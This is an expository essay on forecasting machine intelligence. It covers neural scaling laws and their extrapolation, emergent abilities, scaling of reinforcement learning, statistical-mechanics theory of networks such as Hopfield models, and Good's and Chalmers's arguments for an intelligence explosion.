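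The practical advice held up better than the constants. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20, the figure their other two methods supported. The corrected formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held. But Hoffmann and colleagues had tested only ratios up to about 100 tokens per parameter, as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) pointed out. A company that expects heavy use of its model may prefer a smaller one trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run. The original experiments provide little evidence about how such a model will perform.

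Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They projected the fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most and least optimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the predicted compute needed to reach the same loss. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those predictions differ by one and a half to three years on when a developer will reach a given loss.

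Part of this spread arises because the standard fitting procedure often misses the best fit. A better search would narrow the spread, but perhaps not by enough. In an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible but differed 75-fold in the compute they implied.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that omitting the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. In two tests of distant extrapolation, its error was 84 per cent lower than that of Hoffmann's formula in one and 6 per cent lower in the other.

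### The GPT-4 forecast and later tests

Despite these weaknesses, some long-range forecasts have been very good. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most famous one. Before training GPT-4, the company trained smaller models by the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve with a floor to the smaller models' losses on OpenAI code that was not in the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to forecast the final loss, without any results from the run itself. The forecast was highly accurate.

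The same factor of 10,000 separates GPT-4 from the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so OpenAI had already made a forecast across a gap in compute of about that size. But OpenAI published the match as a graph, without stating the error, and kept the model's size and compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the test. Companies also have less reason to publish forecasts that fail.

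The Marin Community, a group that trains language models in the open, has since built a set of 88 runs called Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest runs from the other 81. The largest run used 10²³ FLOP, 333 times as much as the largest run used for fitting. The plain Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149 on average, about twice the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute in the Chinchilla example (though on different text). The Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018. A general-purpose prediction program did better by correcting the Chinchilla fit with details of how each model was set up. It missed by 0.009, though its error on the largest run was 0.032. These results support forecasting from small runs, provided that the forecaster has a better method than the standard formula.

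The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted its law before training five more models with up to 113 times the compute. All five losses were within 1 per cent of the forecast.

Researchers still disagree about how small the experimental models can be. A survey of earlier work had found scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the main cause is careless tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more trials because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million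 parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

So Fairthorne's small networks may mislead mainly because experimenters run them badly, and fixing this takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But Lourie and colleagues also found that careful tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. When they fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because the estimated floors varied greatly.

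Assumptions about the floor, the level below which a model's error cannot fall, can reverse a choice between two designs. A transformer includes steps that keep its signals within a steady range, and designers can place them either before or after each main operation. Among the models that Lourie and colleagues trained, those with the steps before each operation improved faster with size. The fitted curves predict that this design will stay ahead if both designs have the same floor, but that the other will eventually win, at sizes nobody in the study tested, if each may have its own. Lourie and colleagues preferred placing the steps before each operation because that design was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they tested.

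### From loss to ability

No scaling law for loss specifies the loss at which a machine can do the work that people do, which is what a forecaster of machine intelligence most wants to know. The floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, doesn't mark that point, because it measures how unpredictable text is, and a model need not reach it to be intelligent.

Abilities may also appear abruptly as loss falls. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argues that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. A developer could therefore know the next model's loss almost exactly and still be surprised by what it can do.

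Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score answers. The review *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this the mirage hypothesis. If a twenty-token answer earns a point only when every token is right, and each token independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the model scores 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. At 90 per cent per token the score is 12 per cent, at 95 it is 36 and at 98 it is 67. The score rises steeply even though the model improves gradually, and partial credit for each token would have revealed the progress much earlier.

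In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues objected that a smoother score may measure the wrong thing. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On questions with four options and evenly spread answers, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 averages 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, which is half as much, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared only once pre-training loss had fallen to a certain point, and that performance still jumped when they used continuous scores.

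Both sides can be right about different tasks. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, a forecaster can predict performance on it, but only by finding a score that shows small models making progress. OpenAI did this for part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which increases as much when the pass rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent as when it rises from 10 to 100. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training finished, and they were accurate for most levels of difficulty, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

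The forecasts excluded the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems too rarely, if ever, for researchers to estimate a pass rate and extrapolate from it. Fractional designs have the same weakness. This weakness is serious for machine intelligence, because present models lack most of the abilities in question.

Some trends even change direction. A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet without being swayed by how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but the trend reversed with GPT-4.

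*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* (2024) identified another difficulty with multiple-choice tests. To predict the score, a forecaster must know how probability moves among the wrong answers as well as how much the right one gains. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 25, 25 and 20 per cent, but wrong if one of them has 40.

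Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to use.

They also compared results on ten of the tasks with those of a second group, and scores on three followed a different pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in the other's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. These failures are partly due to the experiments. Scores on a reading test called BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second group's data because the models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared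 in the first group's data, which covered a wider range of loss. The figure of 39 per cent therefore describes the methods of the time, as Lourie, Hu and Cho stressed, and better methods may raise it.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tasks without assuming that accuracy follows any particular curve. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. But the network predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far, which is easier than predicting, before training starts, what a machine 10,000 times larger will be able to do.

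A developer who only has to choose between designs has a simpler task. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as they learned from the same data. So the design that needs the least compute to reach a given loss also needs the least to gain the abilities that come with it, even if nobody knows beforehand what those abilities will be. Developers can therefore use scaling laws to find better machines faster, even if the laws don't predict when a machine will match people.

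### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

By 2026 developers were also spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Researchers usually measure progress by the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the curve must flatten. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped formula:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) ÷ (1 + (H/C)^s)

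R₀ is the starting score, M the ceiling, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, H the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s the steepness. The researchers tested the model every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems it had not been trained on. The work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only brought the model to it sooner. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used.

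The ceiling matters most for a forecast, but it is hard to estimate from a short run. Suppose two models start at 20 per cent and s is 1. One has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches half its gain at 100 units of compute, and the other has a ceiling of 100 per cent and reaches half its gain at 200. After 10 units they score 23.6 and 23.8 per cent, a difference that noise would easily hide. After 1,000 units they score 56 and 87 per cent. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about real runs, most of which end long before the curve flattens.

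That study did find that, among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with a lower pre-training loss scored higher. A forecast of pre-training loss therefore helps predict how well the finished model will score, but only for amounts of reinforcement learning that researchers have already tried.

The tested range is much shorter than for pre-training, where OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 10,000 in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both the S-shaped formula and a simpler one, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Both matched the observed runs almost perfectly, but their predictions for much larger amounts of compute differ greatly because only the S-shaped formula has a ceiling. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics and less reliable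 in coding and planning.

Reinforcement learning is sometimes easier to predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained game-playing programs in two simulated environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and its scaling laws held for up to about 100 times the compute. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, were much more predictable than the average number of points won. Games are a narrower test than the range of work people want from language models, so these results give only modest support to long-range forecasts for those models.

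Developers can also spend more compute when a finished model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. *CoScale-RL* (2026) mentions one very simple method, which adds the word "Wait" when a model is about to stop, so that it carries on reasoning. Much less evidence exists on how far such gains can be forecast. The simplest case is repeated attempts with a reliable checker. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

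1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If p is 0.01 per cent, a hundred attempts give only a 1 per cent chance, and it takes about 10,000 to reach 63 per cent. The forecast depends almost entirely on p, and for the hardest tasks p is too small to measure without making thousands of attempts.

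## Statistical mechanics and the behaviour of large networks

A scaling law fitted to data doesn't explain why it should hold beyond that data. Physics once had many laws of this kind. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported measurements showing that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and later physicists derived the same law from the motion of molecules. The derivation also explained when the law fails. It assumes that molecules take up no room and hardly affect one another, which is wrong for a gas under very high pressure.

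A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, far too many to track individually, but statistical mechanics can still derive its pressure, which is an average over their collisions with the walls. Averages over large numbers are steady because a total made up of N independent contributions typically varies by only about 1/√N of its size. The variation is about 10 per cent for 100 molecules and less than one part in a hundred billion for a litre of air, so a few averages describe the gas well enough for most purposes.

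Large systems can also change abruptly. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, although its atoms stay the same. Physicists call such a change a phase transition.

If large networks of simple units behave like gases or magnets, a designer could use a few quantities to calculate which networks will learn, and how many units and examples they need, without building each one.

### Early attempts

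In *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1948) applied this idea to the brain. They argued, as Good did ten years later, that chance determines the details of the brain's wiring, so the brain must work largely by averages.

Their worked example was the reflex that keeps a muscle at a set length. N nerve fibres converge on one neuron, and each carries a signal at a given moment with probability ρ. The neuron fires if enough signals arrive together. The number of signals arriving has mean Nρ and variance Nρ(1 − ρ). With 100 fibres and a threshold of 50, the neuron fires about half the time when ρ is 0.5 and 98 per cent of the time when ρ is 0.6. With 10,000 fibres and a threshold of 5,000, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.51 has the same effect. Many crude on-off signals can therefore give very fine control.

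McCulloch and Pitts compared learning to the gradual magnetisation of a steel bar. They added that the mathematics of randomly connected nets belonged to the theory of changes of state, a part of statistical mechanics that was still incomplete. In 1954 B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley developed the comparison with magnets, and a year later they likened memory to the way iron stays magnetised after the external field is removed. Their analogy was suggestive, but it gave engineers no rule for setting the strength of each connection.

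Rosenblatt wanted to prove theorems showing that certain perceptrons tend towards states that usefully separate one class of stimuli from another. Good remarked that Rosenblatt had withdrawn all his theorems, but he was relying on two other people, who told him that Rosenblatt had called both his old and new mathematics incorrect at a symposium in November 1958. Good still thought Rosenblatt was right to try, since correct theorems would save simulation work. Within a few years, Rosenblatt and others proved that if some setting of a single trainable unit separates two classes, Rosenblatt's training rule will find such a setting.

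Good's lecture includes a small example of the kind of result he wanted. A librarian marks each card in an index with r subject terms. Every term has its own n randomly chosen positions out of N, and the librarian punches holes at those positions. The cards can carry the greatest variety of information if about half the positions are punched, which requires

n ≈ N × (1 − 2^(−1/r))

With 100 positions and five terms per card, n, the number of holes per term, is about 13. A card that lacks a given term will have all 13 of that term's holes by accident about once in 2¹³, or 8,192, cases. The librarian can calculate both numbers without testing any cards. Good suggested by analogy that a brain is most economical if a reasonable proportion of it is active at once, but this was a conjecture.

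### The Hopfield network

Little (1974) had found a close analogy between how a brain's state evolves and how a magnet behaves, but in his model all the neurons updated at the same time. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield let each unit update at its own random times. He also let signals run in loops, whereas in most perceptrons they run only forwards. He looked for properties that did not depend on the details of neurons, much as any reasonable force between molecules will produce sound waves.

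Each of the N units is in one of two states, here +1 or −1 (Hopfield used 1 and 0). To store a set of patterns, the designer sets the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = the sum, over all stored patterns, of (state of i) × (state of j)

so the weight is positive if the two units usually agree. A unit then updates by adding up the states of the others, each multiplied by its weight, and taking the sign of the total. Hopfield defined an energy for the whole network, which has the same form as the energy of a magnet:

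E = −(sum over all pairs of w_ij × s_i × s_j)

When a unit changes its state to match the sign of its total, h, the energy falls by 2|h|. Since every change lowers the energy and the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop at a state where no single change can lower the energy further. If the stored patterns are such states, the network can start from a damaged pattern and repair it.

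Take six units and two patterns, A = (+ + + + + +) and B = (+ + + − − −). Units 1 to 3 agree with one another in both patterns, so the weight between any two of them is 1 + 1 = 2, and the same is true of units 4 to 6. A unit from one group agrees with a unit from the other in A but not in B, so the weight between them is 1 − 1 = 0. In pattern A, the six pairs with weight 2 all agree, so the pattern's energy is −12.

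Setting unit 1 of A to −1 raises the energy to −4. Unit 1 then receives 2 from each of units 2 and 3, so it returns to +1 and the energy falls by 8, back to −12. But if units 1 and 2 are both wrong, their combined input flips unit 3, and the network ends at (− − − + + +), the reverse of B. Of the 64 possible states, only A, B and their reverses are stable.

Hopfield also tested how much the exact values of the weights mattered. When he replaced each weight with its sign, +1 or −1, the network could still store 2/π, or about 64 per cent, as many memories at the same accuracy.

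### How many patterns fit

Stored patterns interfere with each other. When a network of N units stores p random patterns and is in one of them, each unit receives a signal of about N from that pattern and random noise of about √(pN) from the rest. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half survived with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into something quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

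Three years later, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the limit for very large networks. A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of atoms tend to align and others to oppose each other, in a random mixture. Physicists had worked out how to average over that randomness, and Amit and colleagues applied their method to random patterns. Let α be the number of patterns per unit and m the overlap, the share of units that match a stored pattern minus the share that do not. In their solution, m must satisfy

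m = erf(m / √(2αr))

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1, and r measures how much the noise grows because the patterns interact. For small α the equation has a solution close to m = 1, which means nearly perfect recall. Above α = 0.138 the only solution is m = 0.

Recall fails suddenly because units in the wrong state cause errors in others. At 0.138 stored patterns per unit, noise alone would put only about 0.4 per cent of units in the wrong state, but this feedback raises the error to about 1.5 per cent, where it levels off. With slightly more patterns, the errors keep spreading and the network loses the memory altogether.

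The calculation also resolved an apparent contradiction. Other researchers had proved that stored patterns are perfectly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, which is 72 for a network of 1,000 units. Amit and colleagues showed that the same network can store 138 patterns if the user tolerates a few errors. Their calculation agreed well with experiment, but not completely. Their *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987) reports that simulated networks above the limit kept some resemblance to the stored pattern, though too little to be useful.

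Hopfield's simulations came first, so the calculation mostly explained something already observed. But it replaced a rough estimate from networks of 100 units with a value for any large network, which is what Good had hoped theory would do.

### Methods taken from physics

Hopfield's network only moves to states of lower energy, as a magnet would at a temperature of zero. Above zero, heat sometimes pushes atoms into states of higher energy. Boltzmann found that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The six-unit network has 4 states with energy −12, 24 with −4 and 36 with +4, so one can calculate exactly how often it will be in one of its four stable states.

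| Temperature | Share of time in a stable state |
|---|---|
| 8 | 23% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 99.8% |

In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues at IBM turned this into a general method of search, simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. Among other problems, they used it to arrange circuits on a computer chip, treating the length of the wiring as the energy. The program proposes random changes. It accepts any change that shortens the wiring, and accepts one that lengthens it by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T). For ΔE = 8, that is 37 per cent at T = 8 and 0.03 per cent at T = 1. By starting hot and cooling slowly, the program can escape many of the local traps that worried Campaigne, but it is certain to find the best arrangement only if it cools far too slowly to be practical.

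Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski used temperature for learning. In their Boltzmann machine, each unit turns on at random, with a probability that depends on the energy it would save. Some units hold the data and others are hidden, free to represent whatever helps. Boltzmann's formula leads to a simple training rule:

change in w_ij ∝ (how often i and j are on together with data present) − (how often when the machine runs freely)

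If two units are on together 70 per cent of the time with data present and 40 per cent of the time without data, the weight between them rises. Training stops when the machine, running without data, produces the same statistics as the data. The rule is exact but slow, because the machine must settle before anyone can measure either frequency.

Diffusion models, which became the standard image generators around 2022, have a similar origin. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, such as a drop of ink spreading in water. They added random noise to images in many small steps and trained a network to undo each step. If every step replaces 2 per cent of an image's variance with noise, the original's amplitude falls to 13 per cent after 200 steps, and the image is almost gone after 1,000. The trained network can then start from pure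 noise and work backwards to a new image.

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), described their methods as "the foundation of today's powerful machine learning". This overstates their role if it means that today's methods descend directly from theirs. Stacks of simplified Boltzmann machines helped revive deep networks in 2006, but within a few years researchers found they could train deep networks without these machines. Language models learn by gradient descent, which uses ordinary calculus to find the small change in each weight that reduces the loss.

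### What the theory predicts about learning

A Hopfield network's weights are set by a fixed rule. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how much a network could store with the best possible weights. She calculated what fraction of all possible settings of a unit's N weights would give the right answer for every one of p random patterns. The fraction shrinks as p grows and reaches zero at p = 2N.

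The electrical engineer Thomas Cover had reached the same limit in 1965 by counting. His formula equates the chance that some setting can correctly classify p randomly labelled patterns with the chance of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

| Patterns per weight | Chance with 10 weights | Chance with 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
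| 3 | 3% | under 0.000001% |

The change at two patterns per weight is gradual in a small unit and almost abrupt in a large one, so physicists treat it as a phase transition. Gardner's method also works for questions that Cover's counting cannot easily answer. For example, the limit falls from 2 patterns per weight to about 0.5 if each pattern must clear the threshold by a margin as large as the typical random variation in the unit's total.

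A limit like this shows how much a learning rule could be improved. Hopfield's learning rule stores 0.138N patterns where 2N are possible, so a better rule could store up to fourteen times as many. *A three-threshold learning rule approaches the maximal capacity of recurrent neural networks* (2015) describes a rule that comes close to this limit.

These calculations can also go badly wrong. In *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network*, the simplest version of the spin-glass method gave a capacity per connection that grew as the square of the number of hidden units, while a more careful version gave one that grew as the base-2 logarithm of that number. With 64 hidden units, the first gives about 4,096 and the second about 6. The physicists could tell which calculation to believe because the smaller figure matches a theoretical upper bound.

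Storing random patterns involves no rule to discover, so Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, studied networks that learn a rule from examples. They treated training as a random process with a temperature. In 1990, Géza Györgyi calculated that this kind of learning can improve abruptly. The calculation concerns a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, chosen to agree with every label that another perceptron of the same kind gives to random examples. A very large perceptron still gets about a quarter of new cases wrong with just under 1.245 examples per weight, but its error drops to zero just above that number.

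When weights can take only two values, a wrong candidate cannot be arbitrarily close to the teacher. With 100 weights there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and even the closest wrong ones, which differ from the teacher in one weight, mislabel about 6 per cent of cases. Each new example rules out some candidates, and at the critical number of examples practically every wrong one has been eliminated. With continuous weights, some wrong candidates are always closer still to the teacher, so the error falls gradually.

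Here physicists predicted an abrupt change by calculation, and it appears in the error rate, so it is not an artefact of scoring, as some sudden abilities are alleged to be. But the result only shows how many examples are needed to determine the answer, not how a machine could find it. Trying 10³⁰ candidates one by one is infeasible, and practical training methods need more examples than the theoretical minimum, so a forecaster who expected machines to learn the rule at the threshold would be too optimistic.

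### Theories of scaling laws

Theories from around 1990 typically predicted that a network with continuous weights, learning a rule it could represent exactly, would have an error inversely proportional to the number of examples, so ten times the data would cut the error tenfold. In the Chinchilla fits for language, ten times the data only about halves the part of the loss that comes from limited data. The older theories led physicists to expect smooth improvement but gave the wrong rate for language.

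Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, offered a reason for the slower rate. Suppose the data varies in d independent ways, so that each example is a point in a space of d dimensions. With D examples, the distance from a new point to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network fills the gaps with roughly straight lines, its error is proportional to the square of that distance, and a loss that measures squared error is proportional to the fourth power:

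excess loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

Extra data helps a great deal in one or two dimensions but very little in forty. The published Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 implies about 14 dimensions, the corrected exponent of 0.366 implies 11, and the value of 0.095 that Kaplan's team found for data implies 42. The theory explains the shape of the curve but does not predict its slope, because there is no agreed way to measure the dimension of text independently.

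In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different theory that also predicts a power law. In it, a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most commonly useful. If the usefulness of the k-th skill falls as k^(−1−a), the loss that remains after n skills falls as n^(−a). The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the total loss declines smoothly because there are so many skills. A good fit to a smooth curve is therefore not evidence for this account over the geometric one.

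Experiments on artificial data can help to distinguish between such theories. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers to predict a walker's next stop on a random network of linked points. Scaling laws appeared even when the correlations in the data did not follow a power law, so they do not require a power law in the data, such as the one in Michaud's account. Two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens also reproduced several of the main results for language.

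*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) raises the possibility that the exponents are fixed, in which case theorists should focus on the coefficients. In the original Chinchilla formula, a design that halved the coefficient for model size would reduce the loss as much as making the model 7.7 times larger.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case that such results will grow into a general theory. They propose to call it learning mechanics and expect it to describe averages over the training process rather than every weight. They point out that networks are unusually easy to study, because an experimenter knows the exact equation by which the weights change and can record every weight at every step, which no physicist can do with a gas. The obstacle is therefore the complexity of the process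 rather than a lack of access to it.

One regularity they cite is the edge of stability. Suppose the loss near a minimum is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x, so the size of x grows without limit if λ exceeds 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained on their whole data set at each step, the curvature tends to rise to this limit and stay near it, although one would expect a sensible learning rate to keep it well below. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature rises to about 200, and training continues successfully but unevenly. Theorists explained this after the experiments had revealed it.

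The scaling rule µP is the best example of a useful prediction made in advance. It corrects for two effects that grow with the number of inputs to a neuron. The total effect of changes made in training grows in direct proportion to that number, while the contributions of the random starting weights partly cancel and grow only as its square root. Yang and Hu derived both corrections from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and experiments then confirmed that training settings tuned on small networks also worked on larger ones.

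An infinite limit can also remove what a theorist wants to explain. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues used a different scaling to solve exactly how infinitely wide networks train. In that limit each weight moves so little that the network only reweights the features it started with and never learns new ones. This makes the mathematics much simpler, but it leaves out feature learning, which accounts for a good deal of deep networks' success.

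### Progress without theory

Simon and colleagues concede that people still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. The record since 2012 supports this. No physical theory led to the transformer, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from a fitted curve that nobody had derived from theory. Most of the recent progress therefore did not require a statistical mechanics of networks.

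They reply that technology often comes before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. Thermodynamics then improved engines and explained much else. Aerodynamics similarly developed alongside aircraft that people had built by trial and error. This is a good defence of the research, but it weakens the theory as a ground for expecting machine intelligence, because steam engines worked before there was a theory of them. For the same reason, a delay in the theory is weak evidence that success is far off. Better theory may still bring success sooner by reducing the number of experiments needed.

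The premise linking statistical mechanics to machine intelligence was that intelligence is a bulk property of large networks, governed by a few quantities. Scaling laws support part of this, since size, data and compute largely determine a model's loss. But unlike the molecules of a gas, the parts of a trained network are not interchangeable. Shuffling the weights within each layer would not change their average, and yet the model would produce nonsense.

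Amit and colleagues knew which patterns their network was supposed to recall. They could therefore define success exactly, using a quantity m that measures how closely the network's state matches a stored pattern, and calculate the point at which recall fails. Nobody has a comparable measure of the ability to do the range of intellectual work that people do. Until somebody finds one, even a theory that derived every constant in a scaling law would predict only the loss.

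## The argument that machines will help design better machines

Trials, fitted curves and theory all require researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Machines might do some of this work, but people who say so often conflate two claims. The first is that machines far less able than people can help designers work faster. The second is that a machine that surpasses its designers will design a better machine, which will design a better one still, until machines are far more able than people.

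Machines can bring the first machine intelligence nearer only by assisting the researchers who are trying to build it. Suppose those researchers would need another 20 years without help. If help from machines raises the pace of their work by 10 per cent every year, they will finish in about eleven. A forecaster who learns that the finished machine could redesign itself within a week can predict much more about the year after success, but very little more about when success will come.

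### Both claims in Good's writing

In his 1958 lecture, Good stated the intelligence explosion plainly but left little room for artificial brains to help with design before it began. He thought that no mechanical brain would be "really useful" until it was near a critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good did value simulations on ordinary computers, mainly because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Yet the first work in his list of references was a case of a computer assisting research, in which Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues used a large machine to test a theory of how groups of neurons act together.

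Good's 1962 essay has the clearest description of how computers could help people develop machine intelligence. Programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger and more intuitive units, and Good expected this to make work on artificial intelligence expand exponentially for about eight years. In this account, the computer lets people try their ideas sooner but contributes none of its own. The explosion comes later, after people have educated a machine, taught it how it is built, and asked it to design a larger and far more economical one. An editor of the volume cautioned in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time.

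By 1965 Good expected machine assistance to speed progress partly by attracting funding. He wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps be performed by people and machines working closely together. In chess, for example, the machine would supply speed and accuracy, and the person would supply imagination. He thought such feats would probably attract large grants by about 1980. The expectation of an intelligence explosion could also bring the first ultraintelligent machine sooner, if it persuaded investors to fund the work.

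### The explosion argument, premise by premise

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers added that if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so it could design a machine better than itself.

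Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the whole argument in three premises:

1. Machines will reach the human level before long.
2. If they do, machines more intelligent than any person will soon follow.
3. If those exist, machines far more intelligent than any person will soon follow.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise also applies only if nothing, such as a war, a loss of interest or a ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities. He thought the most likely obstacle was active prevention or a lack of will.

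Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Like Good, he also argued that people, who have foresight, should work much faster than blind evolution did. Neither argument involves help from machines, so the explosion argument depends on a first success that it cannot itself give us reason to expect. Chalmers put the chance of human-level machines before 2100 at somewhat over a half and said he would be surprised to see them before about 2040.

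The second premise depends on how people build the first machine. If they train it, they can probably improve the training method or train for longer, but if they copy a brain, a more accurate copy will not be any cleverer. Good had expressed a similar premise in terms of cost. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that, at double the cost, the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. This was a guess, and in a note to his 1962 essay he had mentioned the possibility that a brain above a certain size cannot be organised, just as a business or a country can be too large, though he found other explanations of the evidence more acceptable.

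Chalmers based the third premise on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gain halves with each generation, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

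Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He regarded the difference in their design ability as small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it does not show whether gains would last through dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

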